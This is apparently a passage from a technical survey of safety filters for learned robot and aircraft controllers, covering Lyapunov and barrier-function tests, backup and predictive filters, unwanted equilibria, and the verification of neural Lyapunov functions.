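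While the robot drives, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead. For each backup, it intersects the stored regions for the curvature bands that the robot might meet there. The resulting region is at least as large as the intersection over all curvatures, and usually larger. The module predicts where the learned controller's command will take the robot, and accepts the command if the predicted state lies in the region for at least one of the two backups. Otherwise, the backup that certified the previous command takes over. During a recovery, the module can switch to a backup with a shorter worst-case recovery time but never to one with a longer time, so it cannot alternate between them. It returns control to the learned controller once the robot is inside the ellipse, and the design can also require the robot to be inside by a margin.

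The module tests whether a state lies in a region of attraction that also respects the one-metre limit. It does not require each command to lower V. Jäger and colleagues justify returning control to the learned controller immediately with a theorem about switching between controllers that share a Lyapunov function. But nobody has shown that the learned controller lowers that function, so protection after the return depends on the next check.

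Using both backups let the decision module switch a little later. Jäger and colleagues first measured this in simulations that used the same equations as the proof, with the path follower in place of the learned controller. At 1.5 metres per second, the module switched at an average of 0.44 metres from the path with both backups and 0.39 metres with only the faster one. In each of 4,000 runs, a fault reversed the steering for three seconds. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in every run.

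That was not enough on the physical robot, or in a simulator that included wheel slip. The table gives the largest distances from the path under deliberate faults. The simulator figures are for each backup alone on one circular path. The robot figures also include the two backups together, and combine results from three circles of different curvature.

| Prediction | Largest distance, simulator | Largest distance, robot | Robot: violations / interventions |
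|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 / 48 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 / 58 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 / 129 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 / 70 |

All three violations at ten steps happened when the module could use both backups, so the extra freedom reduced the safety margin on the real robot. The proof assumes a robot that reaches any commanded speed and turning rate instantly and never slips. Jäger and colleagues found the fifteen-step margin by experiment, so the evidence that the physical robot is safe is empirical.

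Another test used a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban course, with a twelve-step prediction, the backup intervened briefly about once per run and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These figures exclude interventions caused by breaks in the planned path at the start and end of the course. The test included no runs of the network alone, so it does not show whether the network would have broken the limit without the backup.

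The module used little of the 50-millisecond control period. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. However, the robot carried an Intel Core i7 processor, which is much faster than a small drone's flight computer.

### Accepting an action only if a safe continuation exists

A predictive filter computes a recovery at every step instead of looking up whether one is possible. Suppose a drone is climbing at 2 metres per second towards a ceiling 1.3 metres above it, and its backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Holding a candidate acceleration of +1 metre per second squared for a tenth of a second would take the drone up 0.205 metres and leave it climbing at 2.1 metres per second. It would then need another 1.10 metres to stop and would just hit the ceiling, so the filter rejects the candidate. With a command of 0, the drone could still stop within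 1.2 metres, so the filter lets it keep climbing for now.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) formulates this idea as an optimisation problem. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learned controller proposed. The predicted states and actions must respect all limits, and the last state must lie in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. If the proposed action can itself begin such a sequence, the filter sends it unchanged.

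If the search fails, the filter can follow the rest of the last successful plan, which leads from the present state to the terminal set. If later searches also fail, the machine reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over. With a perfect model, one successful plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the machine safe from then on. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned trajectory with a tube that contains the true trajectory with a chosen probability, and tighten the limits to allow for its width. They illustrated the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting.

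The filter has to optimise a whole trajectory in every control period, and it depends heavily on its model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem in which the plan may violate the state limits, but with a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and following it steers the machine back towards the states where the original filter works.

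*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces the search with a simulation of one fixed backup controller. The program simulates one step under the learned controller, then up to N steps under the backup. It accepts the learned action if the simulated machine reaches a forward invariant set without leaving the safe states, and otherwise uses the backup.

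The proof works by induction. Suppose the backup can bring the machine safely into the invariant set from its present state. If the program accepts the learned action, the simulation has shown that the backup can also do so from the next state. If the program rejects the action, the backup carries out the first step of its recovery and can complete the rest from the next state. Safe recovery therefore remains possible in both cases. Computation time grows in proportion to N, and if the program runs out of time, it can reject the action.

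Bastani's backup has two parts. A recovery policy brings the machine close to rest, and a linear controller then keeps it there. The simulation tests the recovery policy every time, so only the linear controller needs a proof in advance, and the recovery policy can be a neural network. To prove the linear controller safe, Bastani finds a sublevel set of a function V that never increases under that controller. V need not be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, so the proof guarantees safety but not convergence.

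Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. In runs as long as those in training, the learned policy was always safe without the shield, and the shield only slowed the cart. In runs five times as long, the learned policy was almost never safe without the shield, but with the shield it was always safe. The method assumes that the dynamics are known exactly. Bastani notes that even for the cart, the proof covers only a polynomial approximation of the motion.

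Both methods have successors for learned models: *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). These filters enforce limits on the state but do not require the Lyapunov function V to decrease. The predictive filter of Didier and colleagues also enforces stability.

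### Corrections that the learner does not receive

Any of these responses can make the machine carry out a different command from the one the controller issued. A controller that adapts during operation may adapt incorrectly if it receives no information about the difference.

Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, simulated an aircraft flown by a conventional controller, with a neural network that continually adjusts estimates of how the real aerodynamics differ from the model. A filter with a barrier test limits bank and pitch to 30 degrees and also limits rotation rates. If the guidance system commands a steeper bank, the filter holds the aircraft at the limit, and the aircraft falls short of its reference. An error in the aerodynamic model could cause the same shortfall, so the network adjusts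 its estimates and commands a stronger turn. The filter removes the extra command, the shortfall remains, and the estimates keep growing.

A simplified version for one axis shows the mechanism. Let e be the tracking error, k a positive constant of the conventional controller, Δ the effect of the unknown aerodynamics, n the network's compensation, and h the effect of the part of the command that the filter removes. Then

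e′ = −ke + n + Δ − h.

A reference model computes the error m that would remain if the aerodynamic model were perfect, m′ = −km. The network's task is to keep e − m near zero. Subtracting the equations gives

(e − m)′ = −k(e − m) + n + Δ − h.

To hold e − m at zero, n must equal h − Δ, so the network has to cancel the filter's correction as well as the aerodynamic error. Raguse and colleagues subtract h in the reference model too, so that m′ = −km − h. h then drops out of the difference, and the network only has to cancel Δ. For example, if k = 1, h stays at 2, and n already cancels Δ, then e and m both settle at −2, so their difference is zero and the network has nothing to correct. This technique, *pseudo-control hedging*, was originally used for actuators that had reached their limits.

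In the simulated flight, the filter intervened at about 35 and 65 seconds. Hedging kept the network from compensating for the filter, whereas without it the network's estimates grew until they reached the bounds the designers had set. The evidence is one simulated scenario, and Raguse and colleagues say only that the growth could degrade stability. Hedging should work equally well with a Lyapunov filter, because the hedging signal h is the effect of the difference between two commands and does not depend on the barrier test.

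### Training with a filter and running without one

Projection can also interfere with training because, as Raguse and colleagues point out, it can turn different commands into the same one. When the height-hold drone is motionless and one metre too high, candidates of +1 and +5 both become −0.5 and earn the same reward, so the network gets no signal that +5 is worse.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) penalizes rejected actions in the reward. Its barrier test limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, and the limit drops as the robot gets closer. During training, a projection corrects actions that fail the test. The reward falls with the size of the failure and with the distance between the original action and the corrected one. The aim is a policy that rarely needs correcting, so that the robot can run without a filter.

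They compared the ingredients on a simulated task where a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Filter on in operation | Filter off in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

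A policy trained with the filter alone did worse when the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one, because it had learned to depend on the corrections. The safety reward accounts for almost all of the success without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The training filter helped more when random disturbances affected the motion, where policies trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts, against 87.6 per cent with the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster. Even for the best policy, switching off the filter in operation raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

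Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. They argue that noisy state estimates and limited onboard computing make a filter impractical on such a robot. It walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them, and climbed stairs without seeing them. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms, but climbed up and down with the CBF-RL policy. The hardware results are demonstrations without success rates, so they do not show how often the humanoid would fail.

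## How stability differs from safety

Stability means that a machine returns to its goal. Safety, in the sense used here, means that it never enters a forbidden state. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the distinction to software verification, where a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Asymptotic stability is a kind of liveness. A machine can be stable or safe without being both, so a filter that enforces one property may let the other fail.

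### A falling V that ends on the ground

Suppose the height-hold drone's target is only one metre above the ground, so the drone crashes if it reaches p = −1. It starts half a metre above the target, sinking at 2 metres per second, which gives V = 3.25. At α = 0.5, the continuous decrease test requires an upward acceleration of at least 1.04 metres per second squared. Suppose the controller always chooses the weakest upward action that passes the test.

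V then falls at exactly the required rate, so V = 3.25e^(−0.5t). The weakest action that passes the test rises to about 1.3 metres per second squared and then drops slightly. The drone hits the ground after 1.19 seconds at 0.52 metres per second, even though V has fallen to 1.79 and every command has passed the test.

This crash was avoidable. From the same start, the rule u = −p − v also passes the decrease test at every moment, but it stops the drone 14 centimetres above the ground and then lifts it back to its target. The test cannot distinguish the two flights because V does not depend on where the ground is. V was decreasing mainly because the drone was losing speed, which can outweigh a growing height error.

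A controller can be safe without being stable. A drone that hovers forever half a metre above its target never touches the ground, but it never returns to its goal either. A safe route sometimes has to raise V. Suppose a drone is 2.5 metres from its goal, and a wall half a metre in front of it extends 3 metres to each side. The ends of the wall are 3.6 metres from the goal, so the drone must first move away from the goal to get around. In slow flight, V is nearly the squared distance to the goal, so it has to rise from about 6.25 to 13. A strict decrease test would block every such detour.

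### Sublevel sets as safe sets

A Lyapunov function can guarantee safety if one of its sublevel sets lies entirely inside the set of allowed states. Since V is at least ¾p², the drone's height error cannot exceed one metre while V ≤ 0.75. A drone that starts with V ≤ 0.75 and passes every decrease test therefore never goes below ground level. The crash above began at V = 3.25, far above this limit.

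Such sets are often much smaller than they need to be. A drone hovering motionless two metres too high has V = 4, so the set excludes it, even though there is no hazard above it. The set takes its shape from V, and the nearest limit determines its size in every direction. The decrease test also makes every smaller sublevel set forward invariant, so a drone that has come close to its target is not allowed to move away again. Ames and colleagues call this overly restrictive for ensuring safety.

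Wang, Han and Egerstedt (2018) measured the loss in *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares*. One example is a mass on a spring with three circular forbidden regions in its state space and the same V as the height-hold drone. The largest sublevel set that avoids all three circles is the ellipse V ≤ 5.86, which touches one of them. Wang and colleagues then let a separate function define the region's boundary, while still requiring V to fall everywhere inside. The resulting ellipse need not be centred on the goal, and its area, calculated from the published equation, is about four times as large. In a three-dimensional example without obstacles, the same method enlarged the proven region of attraction by 297 per cent.

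### The barrier condition

The separate function, a *barrier function* h, is zero or positive at allowed states and negative at forbidden ones. (Some works, including the review by Kushwaha and Biron, use the opposite sign.) In the 1940s, Mitio Nagumo showed that if the set of allowed states has a smooth boundary, a machine stays inside the set exactly when h never decreases at that boundary. Several later methods required that h never decrease anywhere in the set, which is much stricter than necessary.

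*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) limits how fast h can fall, with a tighter limit as the machine approaches the boundary. In the simplest version, the condition is h′ ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive number. A function h is a *control barrier function* if, at every state concerned, some action satisfies this condition. Like the decrease test, the condition is linear in the action when the equations of motion are, so a filter can enforce it by projection.

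| | Decrease test | Barrier condition |
|---|---|---|
| Function | V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere | h is zero or positive at allowed states and negative elsewhere |
| Requirement | V′ ≤ −αV | h′ ≥ −γh |
| Consequence | V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt) | h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) |
| In words | V must fall at least this fast | h may fall at most this fast |

The two tests differ even when they use the same V. Suppose h = 0.75 − V, which is positive inside the safe ellipse. At V = 0.25, the barrier condition with γ = 1 allows V to rise by up to 0.5 per second, but the decrease test with α = 0.5 requires V to fall by at least 0.125 per second.

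The obvious barrier function for the ground is the drone's height above it, h = p + 1. But h′ = v, which does not contain the action, so the condition cannot be applied directly. Limits on position usually have this problem, because motors change speed first and position only later. Ames, Coogan and colleagues deal with it by applying the condition twice. For the drone, let

r = h′ + kh = v + k(p + 1).

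Keeping r at or above zero means that the drone never sinks faster than k times its height. Requiring r′ ≥ −kr brings in the action:

u ≥ −2kv − k²(p + 1).

With k = 2, the drone in the crash example must initially accelerate upwards at 2 metres per second squared or more, almost twice what the decrease test required. If the controller always chooses the weakest action that satisfies the barrier condition, the drone's height after t seconds is (1.5 + t)e^(−2t) metres. The height never reaches zero, but after three seconds the drone is about a centimetre above the ground and still sinking. The barrier condition prevents the crash but does not return the drone to its target.

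### Imposing both tests

A filter can impose both tests at once. For this drone, with α = 0.5 and k = 2, every state has an action that passes both, if the motors are strong enough. The barrier condition keeps the drone off the ground, and the decrease test makes it climb back to its target.

The stability and safety tests can conflict. Ames, Xu and colleagues illustrate this with adaptive cruise control, where the goal is a set speed and the barrier function enforces a gap to the car in front. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second with a set speed of 30, and the car ahead is travelling at 22. The required gap is two seconds of travel, or 50 metres, and the actual gap is also 50 metres. With V equal to the squared speed error and α = 0.5, the decrease test requires an acceleration of at least 1.25 metres per second squared. The barrier condition requires braking at 1.5 or more,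 so no action passes both tests.

Ames, Xu and colleagues resolve the conflict by relaxing stability. For a candidate action w, a filter of this kind solves the quadratic program

minimise ‖u − w‖² + Kδ²

subject to V′ ≤ −αV + δ and h′ ≥ −γh.

Only the decrease test has slack, δ, and the weight K sets the penalty for using it. In the cruise-control example, the car gives up its set speed and follows the slower car. This priority makes sense because a late return to the goal is usually tolerable and a collision is not. The program has a solution whenever some action satisfies the barrier condition, but slack in the decrease test always removes the guarantee of convergence.

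Another approach is to find one function that certifies both stability and safety. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) study when this is possible in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*. They assume a bounded allowed set with the goal inside it, and a smooth controller near the goal. They call V and h strictly compatible if V can always be made to fall and, at every point on the set's boundary, a single action makes V fall and h rise. They prove that a strictly compatible pair exists if and only if there is a single Lyapunov function W whose sublevel set W ≤ 1 is exactly the allowed set.

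Because W can always be made to fall except at the goal, its sublevel sets have no holes. In a room with a pillar, the set of allowed positions has a hole, so no sublevel set of W can match it exactly, and redesigning V or h will not remove the conflict.

Where a single function is possible, one inequality replaces two and the relaxation is unnecessary. *Construction of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions from CLF-CBF Pairs* (2026) combines an existing V and h into such a function, and gives examples where a controller based on V alone would have broken the safety limit. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) first verifies that the two functions are compatible under actuator limits, then joins them smoothly.

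### Resting points that nobody designed

A relaxed filter can make a machine stop in the wrong place. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, demonstrated this on a point in a plane whose velocity is the action, about the simplest machine possible. The goal is at (0, 0), and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is

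V = 3x₁² + ½x₂²,

where x₁ is the sideways position and x₂ the position along the line from the goal through the obstacle. Sideways errors therefore count six times as much as errors along that line.

At the point (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle from the goal, V is 10.125. V falls fastest straight into the obstacle, a direction the barrier condition forbids. Sliding 0.3 units around the surface raises V to 10.26, because the sideways error raises V more than the approach to the goal lowers it. The filter therefore stops the machine there, and the slack variable absorbs the whole violation of the decrease test. Reis and colleagues show that the point attracts nearby trajectories and even one that starts at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle.

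If both errors had equal weight, the same slide would lower V, and the slightest disturbance would send the machine around the obstacle. So whether the resting point traps the machine depends on how sharply V curves compared with the obstacle's surface. Reis and colleagues remove resting points on the boundary by rotating V as the machine approaches, so that V's steepest slope no longer points directly at the obstacle. Their method adds a third constraint to the quadratic program. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) object in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that Reis and colleagues only assume the enlarged program has a solution.

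Tan and Dimarogonas also show that relaxation can create resting points away from any obstacle. One example is the unstable system x′ = x + u with V = ½x², α = 0.5, K = 100 and a candidate action of zero. Near the goal, the program penalizes violating the decrease test less than correcting the motion, so the filter barely acts and x drifts away. It settles at 0.2 or −0.2, where the correction balances the drift. Raising K to 10,000 moves these points to 0.02 and −0.02 but does not eliminate them. Tan and Dimarogonas modify the program so that there are no unwanted resting points in the interior and the goal is at least locally stable, though some unwanted points can remain on the boundary.

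Dropping the Lyapunov condition does not solve the problem either. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a controller that would bring the machine to its goal from every state, with a filter that imposes only the barrier condition. Unwanted resting points occur only on the boundary, where the controller's motion and the filter's correction cancel. Their positions do not depend on γ or on which barrier function describes the boundary. The filter can also make the machine loop endlessly or, without suitable settings, run off to infinity.

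For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a bounded forbidden region, like a pillar, produces an odd number of resting points, so there is always at least one. In the best case, this is a *saddle point*, which attracts the machine along one line and repels it in other directions. Trajectories on opposite sides of that line pass the pillar on opposite sides, and almost none end at the saddle. If the allowed region is bounded instead, the number is even and can be zero.

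The analysis by Mestres and colleagues assumes that the controller is already stable, but few neural networks have been proved stable. A barrier filter around a network without such a proof can still keep a drone from hitting a pillar, but the drone may hover beside the pillar and never reach its destination.

### Training the filter to remove them

If the resting points depend on both the controller and the filter, one remedy is to tune the two together. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, April 2026) does this for linear systems. The controller multiplies the state by a matrix of gains. The filter has two adjustable parts, a rate γ and a weighting matrix that determines how much each component of the action contributes to the size of a correction. Changing the weights changes the direction in which the filter deflects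 a command.

At each training step, the program simulates 512 trajectories from random allowed states. It adjusts the gains, the rate and the weights to reduce the squared distance from the goal, both along each trajectory and at its end. A Lyapunov condition on the unfiltered controller restricts each update, so a controller that starts stable stays stable throughout training. The barrier condition applies in every simulation, before and after training.

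Chen and colleagues tested the method on a point in a plane with velocity commands.

| Allowed region | Unwanted resting points before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | Two, one of them attracting | None observed |
| Outside one circular obstacle | One, attracting | Apparently one, unstable |
| A box with five elliptical obstacles | Three attracting, one unstable | Only unstable ones |

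After training, every simulated trajectory reached the goal. The simulations covered only a sample of starting states, however, so they could have missed an attracting point other than the goal that draws in trajectories from a small region. The remaining unstable point in the second test is unavoidable for the reason Mestres and colleagues give. Tuning cannot always remove attracting points either. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle where every stabilising controller leaves an attracting resting point other than the goal. A robot in front of such an obstacle needs a planner that can set an intermediate goal.

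For some linear systems, the filter or controller can be designed, rather than trained, to keep the system safe and stable. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a filter with a single flat boundary preserves stability from every starting state. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a controller that is itself safe and stable, so the filter never has to intervene. This approach does not help when the controller is a neural network that someone else has trained.

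### Flight-envelope protection

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it remains controllable and structurally sound. Keeping the aircraft inside this envelope is a safety problem, while following the pilot's or autopilot's commands without diverging is a stability problem. *Aircraft Stability and Safety* (2026), a study from Turkish Aerospace Industries, uses a control Lyapunov function to stabilise the aircraft during abrupt manoeuvres. It uses barrier functions to limit the aircraft's rotation rates, angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which causes a stall if it grows too large) and load factor (lift divided by weight). The evidence comes from simulations with a nonlinear model of the aircraft's motion in all six degrees of freedom.

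*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights of a modified F-16 with a barrier filter but no Lyapunov test, covering 14 scenarios. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit on load, altitude or position. It kept the aircraft within all these limits, even when the pilot tried to break them, but the pilot remained responsible for getting the aircraft where it was supposed to go.

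Adding a barrier filter to an existing flight controller can also weaken properties that engineers have already established. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) warn that a filter acting directly on the control inputs may change how the controlled aircraft responds and make it less robust. They instead base the barrier condition on a model of the aircraft and its controller together, which leaves the control law unchanged.

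## How Lyapunov conditions are proved for learned controllers

For the height-hold drone, a few lines of algebra prove that V decreases. When a neural network chooses the actions, that algebra no longer applies, so a computer program has to do the proof. What the program must prove depends on how the filter will use V.

### What a filter needs

Write π(x) for the action that a controller π chooses in state x. The *fixed-controller condition* concerns one particular controller. It requires

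V(F(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − λ)V(x)

at every state x in a region. The *available-action condition* requires only that, at every state in the region, at least one action u within the actuator limits satisfies V(F(x, u)) ≤ (1 − λ)V(x).

A filter needs the available-action condition to hold at its own rate λ throughout a sublevel set of V. In the model, the filter then always has an action it can pass, because each passing action lowers V and so keeps the machine inside the set, where another passing action exists.

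If π(x) respects the limits, the fixed-controller condition implies the available-action condition, because π(x) is a passing action. Most published proofs for learned controllers establish the fixed-controller condition, even when V is called a control Lyapunov function. An engineer can still build a filter from such a proof by verifying a small controller together with V, then using V to filter a much larger network.

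The two conditions can hold on different regions. Suppose the drone's motors can accelerate it by at most 1 metre per second squared up or down, and its controller is a single neuron, u = −tanh(p + v). At p = 0.44 and v = 0.65, V is 0.90, so the continuous test with α = 0.5 requires V′ ≤ −0.45. The neuron outputs u = −0.80, which gives V′ = −0.39, so the fixed-controller condition fails. Full downward acceleration would give V′ = −0.75, so the available-action condition holds at the same state.

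When the equations of motion are linear in the action, the available-action condition can be checked without a controller. If each actuator i has the range −mᵢ to mᵢ, the lowest achievable V′ is a − Σmᵢ|bᵢ|, with a and b as in the continuous test. For this drone, the condition is a − |b| ≤ −0.5V. It holds wherever V is at most 1.3 and fails at some states where V is slightly higher.

### Linearising around the goal

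Near the goal, a smooth machine with a smooth controller behaves almost linearly. Replacing both by their tangents at the goal gives x′ = Ax, where A is a matrix. For a quadratic function V = xᵀPx, the rate of change is then

V′ = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

An engineer picks a matrix Q for which xᵀQx is positive at every state except zero, and solves the *Lyapunov equation* AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. This is a set of linear equations, which a computer solves almost instantly even for dozens of states. The equation has a solution that makes V positive away from the goal exactly when the linear system is asymptotically stable. For the drone under u = −p − v, the matrix P of V = p² + pv + v² solves the equation with Q equal to P.

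The result is valid only where the neglected curvature is small, and somebody has to work out how far that is. The tangent of the one-neuron controller is u = −p − v, so linearising gives the same V as before. The true command differs from the tangent by at most |p + v|³/3. On the level curves of V, |p + v| is at most 1.155√V and |p + 2v| at most 2√V, so the difference adds at most 1.03V² to V′:

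V′ ≤ −V + 1.03V².

V therefore falls wherever it is below 0.97, except at the goal. Further out it can rise. At p = 1 and v = 2, for example, V is 7 and grows at 3 per second because the saturated command is too weak. The drone still recovers from there, as can be shown with a different function, ln cosh(p + v) + ½v², which never rises from any state. A small proven region may thus result from a poor choice of V rather than a poor controller.

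### Sum-of-squares programs

Completing the square proved that the drone's V is positive by rewriting it as a sum of squares. A *sum-of-squares program* automates that step for polynomials. It can also prove a claim that holds only on part of the state space.

Take the system x′ = −x + x³ again, with V = ½x². Its fall rate is −V′ = x² − x⁴, which is negative for large x, so it cannot be a sum of squares. To prove that it is positive where x² ≤ c, the program looks for a multiplier s(x), itself a sum of squares, such that

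−V′ − s(x)(c − x²)

is a sum of squares. Where x² ≤ c, the subtracted term is at least zero, so −V′ must be at least zero too. With s = x² the expression simplifies to (1 − c)x², which is a sum of squares for every c up to 1. For c below 1 the fall is strict away from the goal. The program has found the whole region of attraction.

Such a proof covers every state in the region without dividing it into cells or sampling it. The program represents a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables by a matrix with (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. The matrix has 6 rows for two states and degree 4, but 455 rows for the twelve states of a full quadrotor model and degree 6, which means the program has to find more than 100,000 matrix entries. If V and s are both unknown, their product makes the problem non-convex, so programs usually fix one while improving the other.

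The method is poorly suited to neural networks. A tanh is not a polynomial, so an engineer has to approximate it and bound the error. Polynomial constraints can describe a ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, but each neuron then adds a variable.

### Training V against counterexamples

A neural network can also represent V itself, which allows sublevel sets of almost any shape. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) popularised the approach in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. They trained a controller and V together on sampled states, then gave the conditions to a solver that searches a whole region for violations. Each violation became a new training example, and training ended when the solver proved that none remained.

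Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a loop of this kind for discrete-time systems. One of their examples is an inverted pendulum, half a metre long with a mass of 150 grams. The state consists of the pendulum's angle, trained over ±12 radians, and its angular velocity, trained over ±12 radians per second. The controller has 177 parameters and V has about 340.

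The loop runs as follows.

1. The program designs a standard linear controller for the linearised pendulum and trains the neural controller to imitate it. Joint training from random weights often fails to converge.
2. It keeps this controller fixed and trains V. The loss at a state is positive if V fails to drop by a chosen margin over one step, and zero otherwise.
3. It trains the controller and V together. Every ten passes through the data, a gradient search starts from random states, climbs towards the largest rises in V, and adds the violations it finds to the training set.
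4. A verifier divides the region into rectangular cells. For each cell it computes an upper bound on V(next state) − V(x). If the bound is negative in every cell, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program adds what the verifier returned to the training set and repeats step 3.

In step 4 the verifier describes each ReLU neuron exactly, using a yes-or-no variable for any neuron that could switch within the cell. It replaces the pendulum's equations with linear upper and lower bounds, then passes the problem to a commercial optimiser. Because the bounds allow slightly more motions than the pendulum can make, finding no violation proves that the condition holds in the cell, but a reported violation may be real or may result from loose bounds.

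The pendulum could still leave the square region while V falls, so the program also finds the lowest value c of V in a ring around the square that is as wide as the largest possible movement in one step. A state in the square with V below c cannot jump into the ring, because V would have to rise. The part of the square where V < c is therefore forward invariant.

The verifier proves that V falls, but not that it falls by a set fraction. A filter with rate λ would need a proof that V(next state) − (1 − λ)V(x) is negative.

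Ledesma Martin and Pauli also build some of the proof into V's structure. Their most successful form, a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz network* or PLNet, is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the network G stretches the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν. Then V lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖², so it is positive away from the goal whatever the weights, like the V of Cirrincione and Fagiolini. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, as in the main experiments, the farthest point of a sublevel set's boundary is at most four times as far from the goal as the nearest.

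### Proof by splitting the region

Other verifiers use *branch-and-bound*, which bounds V's change over a whole region and splits the region wherever the bound is inconclusive. For the system x′ = −x + x³, suppose the task is to prove that the fall rate x² − x⁴ is positive for x between 0.2 and 0.9. The slope of the fall rate is at most 1.12 in absolute value on that interval, so the fall rate is never lower than its value at the midpoint minus 1.12 times the interval's half-width.

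On the full interval, the midpoint value is 0.21, and subtracting 0.39 gives a bound of −0.18, which is inconclusive. On the right half, from 0.55 to 0.9, the bound is 0.05, which completes the proof there. The left half needs two more rounds of splitting. After seven evaluations, four intervals cover the whole range, each with a positive bound.

If the range started at 0, the splitting would never end. The fall rate is zero at the goal, so every interval that touches the goal gets a bound below zero, however narrow it is. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small ball around the goal. A learned controller's output at the goal may also be slightly wrong. Then the goal is not an equilibrium, V can only rise from zero, and the condition is false there.

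An engineer can close the gap with a separate proof inside the ball, for example by linearising as above or by switching to a linear controller there. Without such a proof, the guarantee is weaker. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that their proof does not establish asymptotic stability of the goal, and that even guaranteeing that the machine settles near the goal requires further conditions. One is that the ball must fit inside a proven sublevel set. Otherwise, the machine could leave both the ball and the region where the proof applies.

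The omitted ball can be large. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a radius of 0.3 for a pendulum with its angle in radians, so the proof does not rule out the pendulum staying tilted by 17 degrees or somewhat more. The model includes a persistent disturbance, which makes exact convergence impossible anyway.

### Tighter bounds mean fewer pieces

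The computation required for branch-and-bound depends on how many pieces it needs, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Wei and colleagues reduce the computation by using curvature. They train V as a *Lipschitz network*, whose layers limit by construction how fast the output can change, and use this limit to derive bounds on V's second and third derivatives.

On a box with midpoint m and half-widths v, the slope-only bound on a function Φ is Φ(m) − K‖v‖, where K limits the slope. A sharper bound uses the actual gradient at the midpoint:

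Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½H‖v‖²,

where |∇Φ(m)| lists the sizes of the slopes and H limits the second derivatives. The uncertain part now shrinks with the square of the box's width. In the worst case, a proof to within a tolerance δ needs a number of boxes proportional to (1/δ)ⁿ with slopes alone and to (1/δ)^(n/2) with curvature, where n is the number of states. With six states, making the tolerance ten times finer multiplies the worst case by a million with slopes alone, but by a thousand with curvature.

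These formulas require smooth functions, and the decrease condition is not smooth when the controller's output hits its limits. Wei and colleagues derive a special bound for that case. Their timing table compares the method, run on a high-end consumer graphics card, with dReal, a general-purpose solver common in earlier work. The times cover only the decrease condition, with a two-layer V.

| System | States | dReal | Wei and colleagues |
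|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 989 s, or no result within an hour | 0.7 s |
| Wheeled robot on a circular path | 2 | 3.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 s |
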